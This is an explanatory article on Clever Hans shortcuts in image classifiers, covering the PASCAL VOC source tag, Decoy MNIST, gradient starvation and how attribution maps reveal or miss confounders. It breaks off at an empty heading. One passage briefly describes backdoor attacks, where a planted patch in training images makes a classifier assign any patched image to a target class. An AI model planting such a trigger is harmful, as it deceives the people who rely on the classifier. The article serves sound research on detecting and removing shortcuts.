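# Clever Hans confounders in image classifiers and their removal by explanatory interactive learning

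## What Clever Hans behaviour means for an image classifier

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of several classes, such as "horse" or "car". It shows Clever Hans behaviour when it gives the right answer because of something in the picture that has nothing to do with the class, such as a copyright tag that appears on many pictures of horses. Such a classifier can do well on a benchmark and then miss a horse photographed without the tag. Explanatory interactive learning (XIL) is a family of training methods meant to remove this fault. Software shows which parts of a picture decided the output, a person marks the parts that should not count, and further training uses these marks to correct the classifier.

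Clever Hans behaviour is named after a horse owned by a Mr von Osten, who showed him to the public in Germany in the early 1900s. Hans tapped his hoof to answer sums, read numerals and name musical tones. Many observers believed that he could reason, but in 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that he could not.

The investigation Pfungst describes in *Clever Hans* relied on comparing questions whose answer the questioner knew with questions whose answer nobody present knew. Asked to read a numeral from a card, Hans answered correctly 98% of the time when the questioner had seen the card and 8% of the time when nobody had. For sums, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst another, so that only Hans could know the total. He got 3 of 31 right, and 29 of 31 when the same sums were repeated with the total known to the questioners. Pfungst then fitted Hans with large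 blinders. Hans answered 89% of the questions correctly when he could see the questioner past them and 6% when he certainly could not. He wore the blinders in both cases, so discomfort does not explain the difference.

The cue was a movement of the head. After asking a question, people bent forward a little to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the expected number, they jerked their heads slightly upward, and he stopped. They did this without knowing it. The signal worked even when the questioner's back was turned, so it did not depend on the face. Finally, Pfungst gave the cue on purpose. He asked for 3 plus 4 but stayed bent forward until the count reached 14, and Hans tapped 14 times. Twenty-six tests of this kind had similar results.

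Ordinary performances could not show whether Hans was working out the answer or reading a cue from the questioner, because the questioner knew the answer. Pfungst had to remove the cue, or supply it at the wrong moment, and see whether the horse's answer changed. Researchers who suspect that an image classifier relies on a spurious cue test it the same way, by removing the cue from pictures or adding it to others and seeing whether the prediction changes.

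### The source tag in PASCAL VOC

Some vocabulary is needed first. A classifier learns from examples, each of them an image with a label, the name of the class to which a person has assigned it. The examples used for learning form the training set. Training adjusts the parameters $\theta$ of the classifier $f_\theta$ so as to lower a loss, a number that grows as the outputs depart from the labels. For $N$ images $x_i$ with labels $y_i$ it is usually an average,

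$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big),$$

where $\ell$ is the penalty for a single image. Developers then score the classifier on a test set, that is, on labelled images held back from training. Neither the loss nor the score contains any term for the reason behind an output. An attribution map gives some information about that: it assigns each pixel or region a score for its part in the prediction, and software commonly displays it as a heatmap. The method that computes the map is an explainer.

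PASCAL VOC 2007, for years a standard benchmark, is a collection of 9,963 photographs labelled for twenty kinds of object. *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) compared two classifiers on it, and *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) extended the comparison.

One was a Fisher vector classifier, a type older than today's neural networks. It computes descriptors of many small grey-scale patches, measures how they deviate from 256 typical patch patterns, and collects the results in one long list of numbers. A linear classifier then assigns a weight to each number. The measurements are made separately for the whole image, for three strips and for four quarters, so a pattern that often appears in one part of the image has its own entries in the list, and training can give them a large weight.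 The other was a deep neural network, which passes the pixels through many layers of simple units.

The measure was average precision, which reaches 100% when a classifier ranks every image that contains the object above every image that does not. Over all twenty classes, the network scored 72.12% and the older Fisher vector classifier scored 59.99%. The network led by more than 24 points on sheep, but by little on horses, where it scored 81.60% against 80.45%. Anyone who saw only these figures would conclude that the Fisher vector classifier had learned to recognise horses about as well as the network had.

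The heatmaps did not support that conclusion. The network's highest scores lay on the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's lay on a small line of text in the bottom left corner that named the photograph's source. Lapuschkin and colleagues found such tags on about a fifth of the horse images, in both the training and test data, and traced them to one horse-themed picture repository. According to Samek and Müller (2019), in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, the organisers had collected the photographs automatically from Flickr, and neither they nor the participants had noticed the tags.

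The heatmaps gave reason to suspect that the Fisher vector classifier relied on the tag, so Lapuschkin and colleagues tested this by editing images. When they removed the tag from a horse picture, the classifier no longer recognised a horse, while the network's output stayed virtually the same. They then pasted the tag into a picture of a Ferrari on a green meadow, which the classifier had correctly identified as not a horse. It now classified the car as a horse, responding to the tag as Hans had responded to his questioner's cues.

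The tag cannot explain all of the classifier's success, since four fifths of the horse images carry no tag. Many of those images show riding tournaments, where the classifier often relied on the hurdles. The edits are demonstrations on individual pictures. The evidence that the classifier relied on the tag more generally comes mostly from heatmaps averaged over the class, in which the bottom left corner again stands out.

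The comparison with the network is also limited because the two classifiers learned from different images. The Fisher vector classifier learned only from the 2007 collection. The network was first trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection whose thousand classes include zebras and sorrel horses, and then adjusted on the 2012 edition of PASCAL VOC. Lapuschkin and colleagues argue that the network did not use the tag largely because of its ImageNet training. The case therefore doesn't prove that neural networks are immune to Clever Hans behaviour, and this network did show it with a different confounder. It needed square inputs, so the researchers had padded each photograph by repeating the pixels at its border. For aeroplanes, this mostly produced plain blue margins, which the network came to use as evidence for "aeroplane". Changing the padding strongly changed its output. Bach and colleagues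 had concluded in 2015 that deep networks base their decisions on the object and ignore the context. Lapuschkin and colleagues discovered the padding problem only when they used software to sort the heatmaps into groups.

### Why the test score could not reveal it

A test set guards against a classifier that has memorised its training images, but not against one that relies on the tag, because the test photographs came from the same collection and the tag appeared with horses in them too. Relying on the tag did not lower the test score and sometimes raised it.

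Suppose a test set has 100 horse pictures, 20 of them tagged. Classifier A recognises the animal in 80 of the 100. Classifier B recognises the animal in 60 of the untagged pictures and gets all 20 tagged ones right by the tag alone. Both find 80 horses, but if the tags were removed, A would still find 80 and B only 60. Horse pictures with the tag removed and car pictures with the tag added would distinguish A from B, but the benchmark contained no such pictures. A larger test set from the same source would have measured the same misleading score more precisely.

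Bach and colleagues therefore call test error "a superficial predictor of model quality" in such a case. A decorrelated test set, in which the cue is absent or unrelated to the label, would have exposed the difference.

### A definition

The horse and the tag have enough in common to yield a definition. A classifier shows Clever Hans behaviour with respect to a cue when:

1. its answers are mostly right on images where the cue accompanies the class as it did in training;
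2. its output changes when the cue changes and everything else in the image stays as it was;
3. the cue is no part of what the task is about.

Let $x$ be an image with label $y$, and let $x'$ be the same image with only the cue altered, whose correct label is still $y$. The classifier $f$ gives $f(x) = y$ but $f(x') \neq y$.

The demand for right answers separates Clever Hans behaviour from plain incompetence. A classifier that fails everywhere deceives nobody.

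Testing whether the output follows the cue takes an experiment, which has two complications. First, dependence comes in degrees. A classifier that uses both the tag and the animal may lose some confidence when the tag is removed but still answer "horse", so it is better to compare the scores than the answers alone. Second, an edit rarely changes only one thing. Cutting out a tag leaves a patch that must be filled, and the filling itself could disturb the classifier. Pfungst had this problem with the blinders and solved it by having Hans wear them in both conditions. In the PASCAL VOC study, the neural network's steady output makes it unlikely that the edit spoiled the picture in general, though the network is an imperfect control because it is a different classifier. Pasting the tag onto the car adds independent support, because a botched deletion cannot explain why an added tag produces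 "horse".

The requirement that the cue be irrelevant is different because no experiment on the classifier and no statistic of the data can settle whether it is met. Suppose every horse picture in a collection has the tag and no other picture does. One person wants to find horses, and another wants to find pictures that came from the repository. The correct labels for the two tasks are the same for every image, so nothing in the collection shows which task is meant, yet the tag is the right cue for the second task. Lapuschkin and colleagues acknowledge that, within the world of such a dataset, it is valid to connect horses with source tags.

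The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) builds the same judgement into its formal framework. It defines a task as a mapping from input features to target features, and $F_{\text{relevant}}$ as the subset of input features that someone considers relevant to solving the task in the intended way. The dataset does not determine that subset. In the survey's running example, photographs of landbirds and waterbirds, the background usually matches the bird. The background is irrelevant if the task is to classify birds by their own characteristics, but if the task is to classify them by habitat, the background is relevant and the plumage is not. The strength of a correlation does not determine whether it is spurious, and the survey explicitly allows for a perfect correlation that is spurious.

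Someone who knows the task therefore has to judge which features the classifier should rely on. In explanatory interactive learning, a wrong reason is a feature that this person says the classifier should not base its decision on, and a right reason is one that it should.

### Neighbouring notions

Several other terms lie close to this one, and authors often use them interchangeably.

A classifier that overfits to noise has fitted accidents of individual training images, such as a speck in one photograph. These accidents do not recur in new images, so the overfitting shows up as a lower test score. Lapuschkin and colleagues write that the Fisher vector classifier "overfitted" PASCAL VOC, but they put the word in quotation marks, since the classifier had fitted a regularity of the whole collection, including the test set.

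An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, sometimes too small for people to notice, that is designed to make a classifier err. Samek and Müller mention stickers that prevent a system from recognising a stop sign. This is not Clever Hans behaviour because the stickers, though irrelevant to what the sign means, never helped the classifier to get stop signs right. Backdoor attacks are closer to Clever Hans behaviour. The attacker adds training images that contain a small coloured patch, all labelled with one target class, and the trained classifier then assigns any image with the patch to that class. *Navigating Shortcuts* counts the patch as a deliberately planted shortcut. Unlike the source tag, which appeared on images that really showed horses, the patch is meant to produce wrong answers. Researchers also plant cues for benign purposes, as in Decoy MNIST, where a grey square in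 the corner of a handwritten digit image encodes the label during training.

A spurious correlation is a correlation in the data between the label and a feature irrelevant to the task. It can exist without any classifier. In the survey's usage, a shortcut arises when a model bases its decisions on such a correlation. In PASCAL VOC 2007, the tag was spuriously correlated with horses, and this correlation became a shortcut when the Fisher vector classifier relied on it. The survey equates Clever Hans behaviour with relying on a shortcut. The definition above agrees in substance but puts more weight on the intervention that demonstrates the reliance.

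The survey also separates two origins of spurious correlations. Some exist in the world, such as waterbirds spending more time near water. Others, such as the source tag, come from how people gathered the data. Better sampling can remove the tag, but even a perfectly representative sample of waterbird photos would mostly have water in the background.

The term "confounder" causes the most confusion because it has two meanings. In causal inference, it means a common cause of two things, which makes them correlate although neither causes the other. In the survey's account of the bird photographs, the bird's characteristics determine both where it lives and whether it counts as a waterbird, so they are the confounder rather than the background. By the same definition, the confounder behind the source tag would be the repository, which supplied the horse pictures and stamped them. In the literature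 on explanatory interactive learning, the confounder is the misleading image feature itself, such as the tag, which correlates with the label in training but does not determine the true class. The survey favours keeping the word for its causal meaning, but the looser usage is well established.

Some shortcuts are effects of the object's presence rather than results of a common cause. For example, a saddle is in the picture because a horse is. It predicts horses well, except in images of unsaddled horses or of saddles in a shop.

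### Rails, water and snow

The source tag is easy to judge because a line of text is clearly not part of a horse, but other cues are harder.

The Fisher vector classifier gave weight to rails when it classified trains. In 2015, Bach and colleagues considered this sensible, and mentioned it together with wheels as evidence for a bicycle and tableware as evidence for a dining table. In 2019, Samek and Müller, who had both worked on the earlier paper, listed the same classifier's use of rails as a Clever Hans case, alongside the copyright tag. The later judgement is better if the task is to say whether a train is in the picture, because rails are still there when the train has left. Wheels pass the same test because they are part of the bicycle. A heatmap over the rails does not show whether the classifier would actually report a train on an empty track.

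The Fisher vector classifier scored 70.88% on boats, about six points behind the network, and its heatmaps put most of the weight on the water below the hull. People and even boats counted as evidence against "boat" where they hid the water. Given a picture of a shipwreck on land, the classifier found strong evidence against a boat and chose "aeroplane", whereas the network still found evidence for a boat in the outline of the wreck. This test is weaker than editing the water alone, since a wreck also differs from an ordinary boat in shape, but together with the heatmaps it makes a good case that the classifier depends on water. That dependence might do no harm for a camera that only watches a harbour entrance, but water is a wrong reason for the general task of recognising boats, which includes those in dry dock or on a trailer.

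Samek and Müller report at second hand that some networks told wolves from huskies mainly by the snow in the picture. Snow is part of neither animal, but it can be useful evidence. If wolves appear in snow more often than huskies do, an observer who sees only a blurred shape should think a wolf more likely when there is snow, and a classifier forbidden to use the snow would lose information. Relying on snow works as long as the classifier is used where that correlation holds. It fails for a husky in the snow, which is an animal that someone would want a wolf detector to get right. Calling snow a wrong reason therefore requires judging both what makes an animal a wolf and where people will use the classifier, and the training images contain neither piece of information.

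## How a small corner square comes to decide the prediction

The source tag got into PASCAL VOC by accident, so nobody could control how closely it followed the label. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) planted the cue in Decoy MNIST themselves, so they could control this. Decoy MNIST later became a standard benchmark for explanatory interactive learning.

### Decoy MNIST

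MNIST is a collection of grey-scale images of handwritten digits, 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Each image has 28 by 28 pixels, 784 in all, with shades from 0 (black) to 255 (white). Ross and colleagues added a grey square of 4 by 4 pixels to a randomly chosen corner of each image. The square covers 16 pixels, about 2% of the picture. In the training set its shade depends on the digit $y$:

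$$\text{shade} = 255 - 25y.$$

In the training set, a 0 gets a white corner square (255), a 3 gets 180, a 7 gets 80 and a 9 gets a nearly black 30. In the test set the shades are random, so they don't correlate with the digits. PASCAL VOC lacked a decorrelated test set of this kind.

The choice of corner carries no information, and a network doesn't need to locate the square. The corners of an MNIST image are normally black, so the pixels in all four corners add up to 16 times the square's shade wherever it sits, which is 2,880 for a 3 and 1,280 for a 7. Recognising a 7 from its strokes is harder because people write the digit with different slants and widths, and with or without a crossbar.

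Ross and colleagues trained a small network with hidden layers of 50 and 30 units. On plain MNIST, its accuracy was 98% on the training images and 96% on the test images. On Decoy MNIST, its training accuracy rose to 99.6%, but its test accuracy fell to 55%. The same network lost only two points between training and test on the plain digits, so ordinary overfitting can't account for a gap that large.

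The network classified one test image of a 7 as a 3. During training, every 7 had come with a square of shade 80 and every 3 with a square of shade 180. In the test image, the shade was unrelated to the digit. Ross and colleagues attribute the answer "3" to the square because two different explainers both highlighted that corner. Repainting the square in shade 80 without changing the strokes would directly test this explanation for this image. For the test set as a whole, the fall in accuracy already shows that the network relied on the squares.

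Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, repeated the experiment with a simple convolutional network, which applies the same small pattern detectors across the whole image. They also added the squares to Fashion-MNIST, a collection of images from ten classes of clothing and other fashion items, and called the result Decoy Fashion-MNIST. Their figures are averages over five training runs. None of the networks in the table had its explanations corrected.

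| Network and images | Test accuracy, no squares | Training accuracy, squares encode the label | Test accuracy, squares random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ross and colleagues, two-layer network, digits | 96% | 99.6% | 55% |
| Friedrich and colleagues, convolutional network, digits | 98.8% | 99.9% | 78.9% |
| Friedrich and colleagues, convolutional network, clothing | 89.1% | 99.5% | 58.3% |

The convolutional network lost about 20 points on digits and about 31 on clothing. Clothing is also harder to classify without squares, so a shortcut may do more damage when the intended rule is harder to learn, but two datasets are weak evidence. The network lost less on digits than the 2017 network did, possibly because of its convolutional design, but the two teams also trained their networks differently.

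### Why accuracy stays above chance

A network that used only the square would get about 10% of the test images right, because a random shade matches the correct class about one time in ten. All three networks did far better, so they must also have learned something about the digits or the clothes.

Suppose that the square alone determines the prediction for a share $p$ of the test images, with 10% of those predictions correct, and that the strokes alone determine the rest, with the usual 96% correct. Then $0.10p + 0.96(1-p) = 0.55$, so $p \approx 0.48$. This is only a rough illustration, because real networks combine the two cues within each image, but it suggests that the square overrode the digit in roughly half the cases.

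Ross and colleagues partly explain the result by saying that the decoy rule is not simple and the digit rule is not complex. The shades for neighbouring digits differ by only 25 on a scale of 255, so a network needs nine fairly exact thresholds to read the code. A slightly imprecise reading confuses a 3 with a 2 or a 4. The digit's strokes can resolve most of these confusions, so a network that also uses them lowers its training loss further. If there were only two classes, one marked with black and the other with white, the strokes would help much less.

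### Two rules that fit the same data

Ross and colleagues also made a dataset in which the competing rules are easier to compare. Its images have 5 by 5 pixels, each in one of four colours. In every image of the first class, the four corner pixels have the same colour, and the three pixels in the middle of the top row all have different colours. Images of the second class satisfy neither condition. A classifier can therefore get every answer right by checking only the corners or only the top row.

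Both rules give the correct labels, but the network learned the corner rule each time Ross and colleagues restarted training from new random weights. When they added a penalty for relying on the corner pixels, it learned the other rule, so it was able to represent both. It therefore learned the corner rule by default because of the training procedure together with the form of the rules.

Ross and colleagues tentatively suggest that the corner rule is easier to learn because it has fewer cases to cover. Four corners can share a colour in only 4 ways, while three pixels in the top row can have different colours in $4 \cdot 3 \cdot 2 = 24$ ways. With few training examples, penalising the corners lowered accuracy, as one would expect if the top-row rule takes more data to learn. However, counting cases is only one way to measure how hard a rule is.

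The same ambiguity exists in Decoy MNIST, where both the shade and the strokes identify the training digits almost perfectly. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* gives such ambiguity as the first reason models learn shortcuts. It explains why a network can end up relying on the square, but why it usually does depends on what happens during training.

### How one cue removes the error that would teach the other

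A model with two weights is enough to show the mechanism. The following example is an illustration, not an experiment from the literature.

Let the label be $y = +1$ or $y = -1$. Each training image supplies two numbers. The square gives $s = 2y$ without exception. The digit cue gives $c = y$ in 90% of the images and $c = -y$ in the other 10%. The model computes a score

$$z = w_s s + w_c c$$

and answers with the sign of $z$. Its loss on one image is $\log(1 + e^{-yz})$, the usual loss for logistic regression. Training starts with both weights at zero and repeatedly adds to each weight the step size, here 1, times

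$$g_s = \text{average of } \sigma(-yz)\, y s, \qquad g_c = \text{average of } \sigma(-yz)\, y c,$$

where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$. These are the gradients of the loss with the sign reversed, so that adding them lowers it. The factor $\sigma(-yz)$ is the probability that the model still assigns to the wrong label, and it scales the contribution of every image. An image that the model already classifies with confidence contributes almost nothing.

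At the start, $z = 0$ and the factor is 0.5 for every image. Since $ys$ is always 2, $g_s = 0.5 \times 2 = 1.0$. The product $yc$ averages $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$, so $g_c = 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.4$. After one step the weights are $w_s = 1.0$ and $w_c = 0.4$.

Now $yz$ is 2.4 where the digit cue agrees with the label and 1.6 where it doesn't. The remaining error is 0.083 in the first case and 0.168 in the second, so

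$$g_c = 0.9 \times 0.083 - 0.1 \times 0.168 \approx 0.06.$$

The signal for learning from the digit has dropped from 0.4 to about 0.06 in a single step. Without the square, it would have dropped only to 0.30. The digit is as informative as before, but using the square has removed most of the error that the digit could have helped to reduce.

At test time, the square's value $s$ is $+2$ or $-2$ at random, regardless of the label. The square moves the score by 2.0 and the digit cue moves it by only 0.4, so the score's sign always follows the square and accuracy is 50%. A model that used only the digit cue would be right 90% of the time. Longer training doesn't help, because the weight $w_s$ keeps growing while $w_c$ approaches $\ln 3 \approx 1.1$, half of the $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$ it would reach without the square.

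The example favours the square by making its signal both twice as large and more reliable. If $s$ were $y$ instead of $2y$, $g_c$ would fall to 0.21 after the first step rather than 0.06, but the square would still decide every answer. Because the square is more reliable, even the best possible predictor based only on the training data would follow it. In Decoy MNIST the strokes are nearly as reliable as the shade, so the shade's influence must depend more on how easy each cue is to learn.

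### Gradient starvation

Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, named this effect gradient starvation. They considered a class in which every image contains a feature $x_1$ and a fraction $\lambda$ of the images also contains a feature $x_2$. Neither feature ever occurs in the other class, so each is perfect evidence when it is present. Let $\alpha$ and $\beta$ be the strengths with which a network has learned to detect the two features, and $v$ the weight that carries the detection to the output. During training $\beta$ grows at the rate

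$$\beta' = \lambda\, \frac{v}{1 + e^{v(\alpha + \beta)}}.$$

The strength $\alpha$ of the common feature appears inside an exponential in the denominator. As the network learns $x_1$, learning of $x_2$ slows almost to a stop. For $\lambda = 0.1$, a network trained until it is 99.99% confident on images with $x_1$ will be at most 72% confident on an image that contains only $x_2$. The proof needs strong assumptions, including that a linear boundary separates the classes.

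Tachet des Combes and colleagues also trained a network on photographs of cats and dogs after brightening all the dogs and darkening all the cats. The network classified every test image modified in the same way correctly, but scored 43.2% on the unmodified test images, which is below chance. The training pictures still showed whiskers, ears and outlines, but the network could separate the two classes by brightness alone. The researchers' explanation is that brightness was informative in every picture, whereas any one detail of an animal appears in only some. The square in Decoy MNIST is likewise informative in every training image, while any particular way of drawing a 7 appears in only some of the 7s.

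*Gradient Starvation* (2020) generalised the analysis. In its formal model each feature has a strength $s_j$, which grows with how prominently the feature runs through the training data, and the trained network has a response $z_j^*$ to it. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if

$$\frac{\mathrm{d} z_2^*}{\mathrm{d}(s_1^2)} < 0,$$

that is, if making feature 1 stronger leaves the network responding less to feature 2, although nothing about feature 2 has changed. The paper proves that this happens for two features of unequal strength when the same training examples involve both. The proof covers very wide networks that behave almost linearly during training, with the cross-entropy loss that most classifiers use. Experiments on ordinary networks extend the result beyond those conditions.

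One of these experiments used two classes of points in a plane, arranged like interlocking crescents. When a straight line could not quite separate the classes, a network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When a slight shift of the points opened a narrow gap between the classes, the network learned to separate them by the horizontal coordinate alone. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard remedies against overfitting did not restore the curved boundary. The same paper retells a thought experiment about a chess book that marks the best move in each position with a red arrow. A network can match every move in the book by following the arrows, and it then has no remaining error from which to learn chess.

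### Simplicity bias

Starvation explains why the cue that the network learns first holds back the others. Simplicity bias, the tendency of ordinary training to find simple rules, concerns which cue the network learns first. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces needed to build a decision boundary that classifies as well as the feature allows. A feature that needs one threshold is simpler than one whose values alternate between the classes in five bands.

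Their best-known test joins two pictures into one image, with a handwritten 0 or 1 from MNIST on top and a car or truck from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, below. A 0 always comes with a car and a 1 with a truck. Four large networks of different designs all reached 100% accuracy. When Shah and colleagues replaced the top half of each test image with the top half of a randomly chosen image, the networks did no better than guessing. Replacing the bottom half in the same way barely changed their outputs. Yet one of the four designs reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the vehicles alone.

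In a further experiment, Shah and colleagues made the simple feature less reliable than the complex ones. In their artificial data, the simple feature could give at most 95% accuracy, while each of many complex features could give 100%. Fully connected networks relied only on the simple feature and stopped at about 95%. When the researchers removed it, the same networks reached 100% with the complex features. The networks therefore had enough capacity and data to learn the complex features.

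*Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) used all ten digits and all ten CIFAR-10 classes and also found that the network relied mainly on the digits. It describes how a network "forgets" the other features once the simple ones suffice to fit the training set. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) returned to the car-and-truck images and reached a milder conclusion. When its analysis counted only the trained networks' top-ranked components as their most important features, the networks generally did use the vehicles.

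These findings are compatible if a network can carry information about the vehicles that has no effect on its final answer. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) offers some support for this. It finds that early layers contribute mostly by encoding the spurious feature and late layers mostly by losing the relevant one, so the relevant feature may survive part of the way through the network. The Decoy MNIST networks are a less extreme case, since their test accuracies show that the digits still affected many answers.

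### What makes a cue strong

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish two senses in which a feature can be strong. Its predictivity is the probability that it indicates the right label, and its availability is how easily a network can extract it from the input. They measure a network's bias towards a shortcut as its reliance on the shortcut minus that of a statistically optimal classifier, because the training data often justify some reliance.

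Hermann and colleagues made one of two features in artificial data more available by amplifying its signal. When both features predicted the label 90% of the time, networks relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they did so even when it was less predictive. This bias was stronger in deeper networks and slight in linear models. Hermann and colleagues also proved, in a simplified setting, that linear networks have no such bias. The two-weight example above is linear, so it can show how starvation works but not all of why a real network relies on an easy cue.

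Size also affects availability. Hermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, on images of a coloured circle and a coloured square whose colours predicted the label. The network relied more on the larger object, sometimes even when the smaller one predicted the label better. This puts the 16-pixel corner square of Decoy MNIST at a disadvantage, since a handwritten digit usually covers more pixels. But the square is still highly available despite its size, because it always has the same shape, can appear in only four places, and can be detected by summing pixels.

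The shortcut's correlation with the label matters too. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) varied this correlation and found that networks learned the shortcut more easily when it was stronger. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) placed a patch on a growing share of the dog pictures in CIFAR-10. As the share rose, networks misclassified more ships that carried the patch and more dogs that did not. In Decoy MNIST the correlation is perfect across the training images, so relying on the shade never increases a network's training loss.

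A few training images that lack the shortcut may not be enough to prevent this. *Navigating Shortcuts* notes that a network with very many parameters can memorise them instead of learning the relevant feature from them. The validation images that developers use to choose between models usually don't help either. Delzer and Bender (2026) point out in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that these images often share the confounder with the training images, as the PASCAL VOC test set did.

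### Deciding the answer or only shifting confidence

The square can influence a network's prediction without deciding it. In the two-weight model, suppose the weights were $w_s = 0.2$ and $w_c = 1.0$. The digit cue would then move the score by 1.0 and the square by only 0.4. If both point to the same label, the model gives that label a probability of $\sigma(1.4) \approx 0.80$. If they disagree, the model still follows the digit cue, but with a probability of only $\sigma(0.6) \approx 0.65$. The square changes the model's confidence but never its answer, so accuracy with random squares is the full 90%. With the weights that training produced after one step, $w_s = 1.0$ and $w_c = 0.4$, reversing the square reverses every answer.

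*Gradient Starvation* reports an experiment with both kinds of dependence. The task, Colored MNIST, is to classify digits as below 5 or not. The digit's colour, red or green, matches the label in 80% to 90% of training cases but only 10% of test cases. A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so shape can predict at most 75% of them, and colour is the better guide during training. A network trained in the ordinary way scored 23.7% on the test set, compared with 73.0% for a network trained and tested on grey digits.

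The paper's remedy, spectral decoupling, penalises large output scores so that the network doesn't become so confident from colour that too little error remains for it to learn the shapes. The resulting network scored 68.4%, but it still used colour. When the researchers erased the digits and left only the colour, which was now usually misleading, both networks scored 9.4%, so both had learned the colour cue. The ordinary network gave its answers with near certainty from colour alone, while the other's confidence was low enough for a digit's shape, when present, to outweigh the colour. The researchers used test data to tune the method, so the scores show that shape can be made to outweigh colour, but not how well the method would work on an unknown confounder.

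When a classifier trained on Decoy MNIST is tested on images with random squares, the square affects accuracy only if it changes a right answer into a wrong one, or occasionally the reverse. A network could therefore recover the full 96% accuracy and still be more confident that a 7 is a 7 when the square next to it has shade 80.

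## What explanation maps reveal about a confounder, and what they miss

The fall in accuracy on images with random squares showed that the networks relied on the squares, but Ross and colleagues could run that test only because they had planted the squares themselves. A developer who doesn't yet suspect a confounder has no such test set. Attribution maps are meant to help by showing where the confounder is. But explainers compute different things, so their maps of the same network can show a bright square, four bright corners, or nothing in the corners.

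### Input gradients

A network computes a score $f_c(x)$ for each class $c$. The input gradient gives each pixel $x_p$ the value

$$E_p = \frac{\partial f_c(x)}{\partial x_p},$$

the rate at which the score changes when that pixel becomes slightly brighter. As Li, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods*, point out, these values are also the weights of the linear function that best approximates the network close to the image. The map therefore measures sensitivity to small changes. It does not measure how much each pixel contributed to the score.

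The difference matters for the decoy square. Suppose a network measures the square's shade by summing the pixels in all four corners. Brightening a pixel in an empty corner changes that sum as much as brightening one in the square, so the gradient map highlights all four corners equally, although three of them are black. Lapuschkin and colleagues saw something similar in a network that played the video game Breakout. The gradients were high around the ball rather than on it, in the places where a ball would have changed the network's output most. The gradients also did not highlight the tunnel that the network had learned to dig through the wall of bricks.

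Input gradients can also nearly vanish where a cue is most decisive. Suppose the square alone raises a score $z$ from 0 to 6 and the network turns it into a probability $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. At $z = 0$ the slope of $\sigma$ is 0.25, but at $z = 6$ it is about 0.0025, because the probability is already 99.8% and can hardly rise further. Taking the derivative of the score instead of the probability avoids the problem at the output, but units inside the network can flatten out in the same way. A related explainer, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight path from a baseline image $x'$, for example a black one, to the real image:

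$$E_p = (x_p - x'_p)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f_c\big(x' + t(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_p}\,dt.$$

In the example, it would credit the square with the whole rise in probability from 0.50 to 0.998.

### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM works on a late layer of a convolutional network instead of on the pixels. Such a layer consists of feature maps $A^k$, small grids that record where in the image the network detected pattern $k$. Grad-CAM first computes a weight for each feature map by averaging the gradient of the class score $y^c$ over the $Z$ cells of the grid, and then adds up the weighted maps:

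$$a_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad E = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k a_k^c A^k\Big).$$

ReLU replaces negative values with zero, leaving only evidence for the class. Software then enlarges the grid to the size of the image. If the grid has 7 by 7 cells and the image has 224 by 224 pixels, each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels, and a small tag blurs into whatever is next to it. With the same grid on an MNIST image, each cell covers 4 by 4 pixels, so the decoy square can fill one cell, but it will still look larger and softer after enlargement.

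Because Grad-CAM discards negative evidence, its map can show nothing at the square even when the square decided the answer. A constructed example makes this clear. Suppose a network has one feature map for strokes and one for the square, each with a total activation of 1, and computes

$$y^{3} = 2\cdot\text{strokes} - 1\cdot\text{square} = 1, \qquad y^{7} = 4\cdot\text{strokes} - 4\cdot\text{square} = 0.$$

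The network predicts "3". Without the square, the scores would be 2 and 4, and it would predict "7". The square changed the prediction by lowering the score for 7 more than the score for 3. But in the Grad-CAM map for "3", the square has a negative weight, so ReLU removes it and only the strokes are highlighted. If this happened across a whole test set, accuracy with random squares would fall sharply, but none of the maps would highlight a square. A blank corner in a Grad-CAM map therefore does not prove that the corner has no effect on the prediction.

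### LIME

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, needs no access to the inside of the classifier. It divides the image into regions, switches random combinations of them off by painting them over, and records the classifier's output for each altered copy. It then fits a linear model

$$g(z) = w_0 + \sum_k w_k z_k,$$

where $z_k$ is 1 if region $k$ is visible and 0 if it is painted over. Copies that resemble the original count for more in the fit. The weight $w_k$ estimates how much the output drops when region $k$ disappears.

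An image might have two regions, the square and the digit, and a class probability of 0.9 for the full image, 0.3 without the square, 0.8 without the digit and 0.2 without either. LIME would then fit a weight of 0.6 for the square and 0.1 for the digit. This comes close to removing a cue and measuring the effect, which explains much of LIME's appeal.

It also has the same weakness as that experiment. Painting the square black produces an image with four empty corners, unlike any training image in Decoy MNIST. Li and colleagues raise this problem for a family of tests that score explainers by altering the image. An altered image can be so unlike the training data that the output changes greatly even if the missing pixels hardly mattered. The map also depends on how the image is divided into regions. If the square shares a region with part of the black background, the map highlights the whole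 region.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

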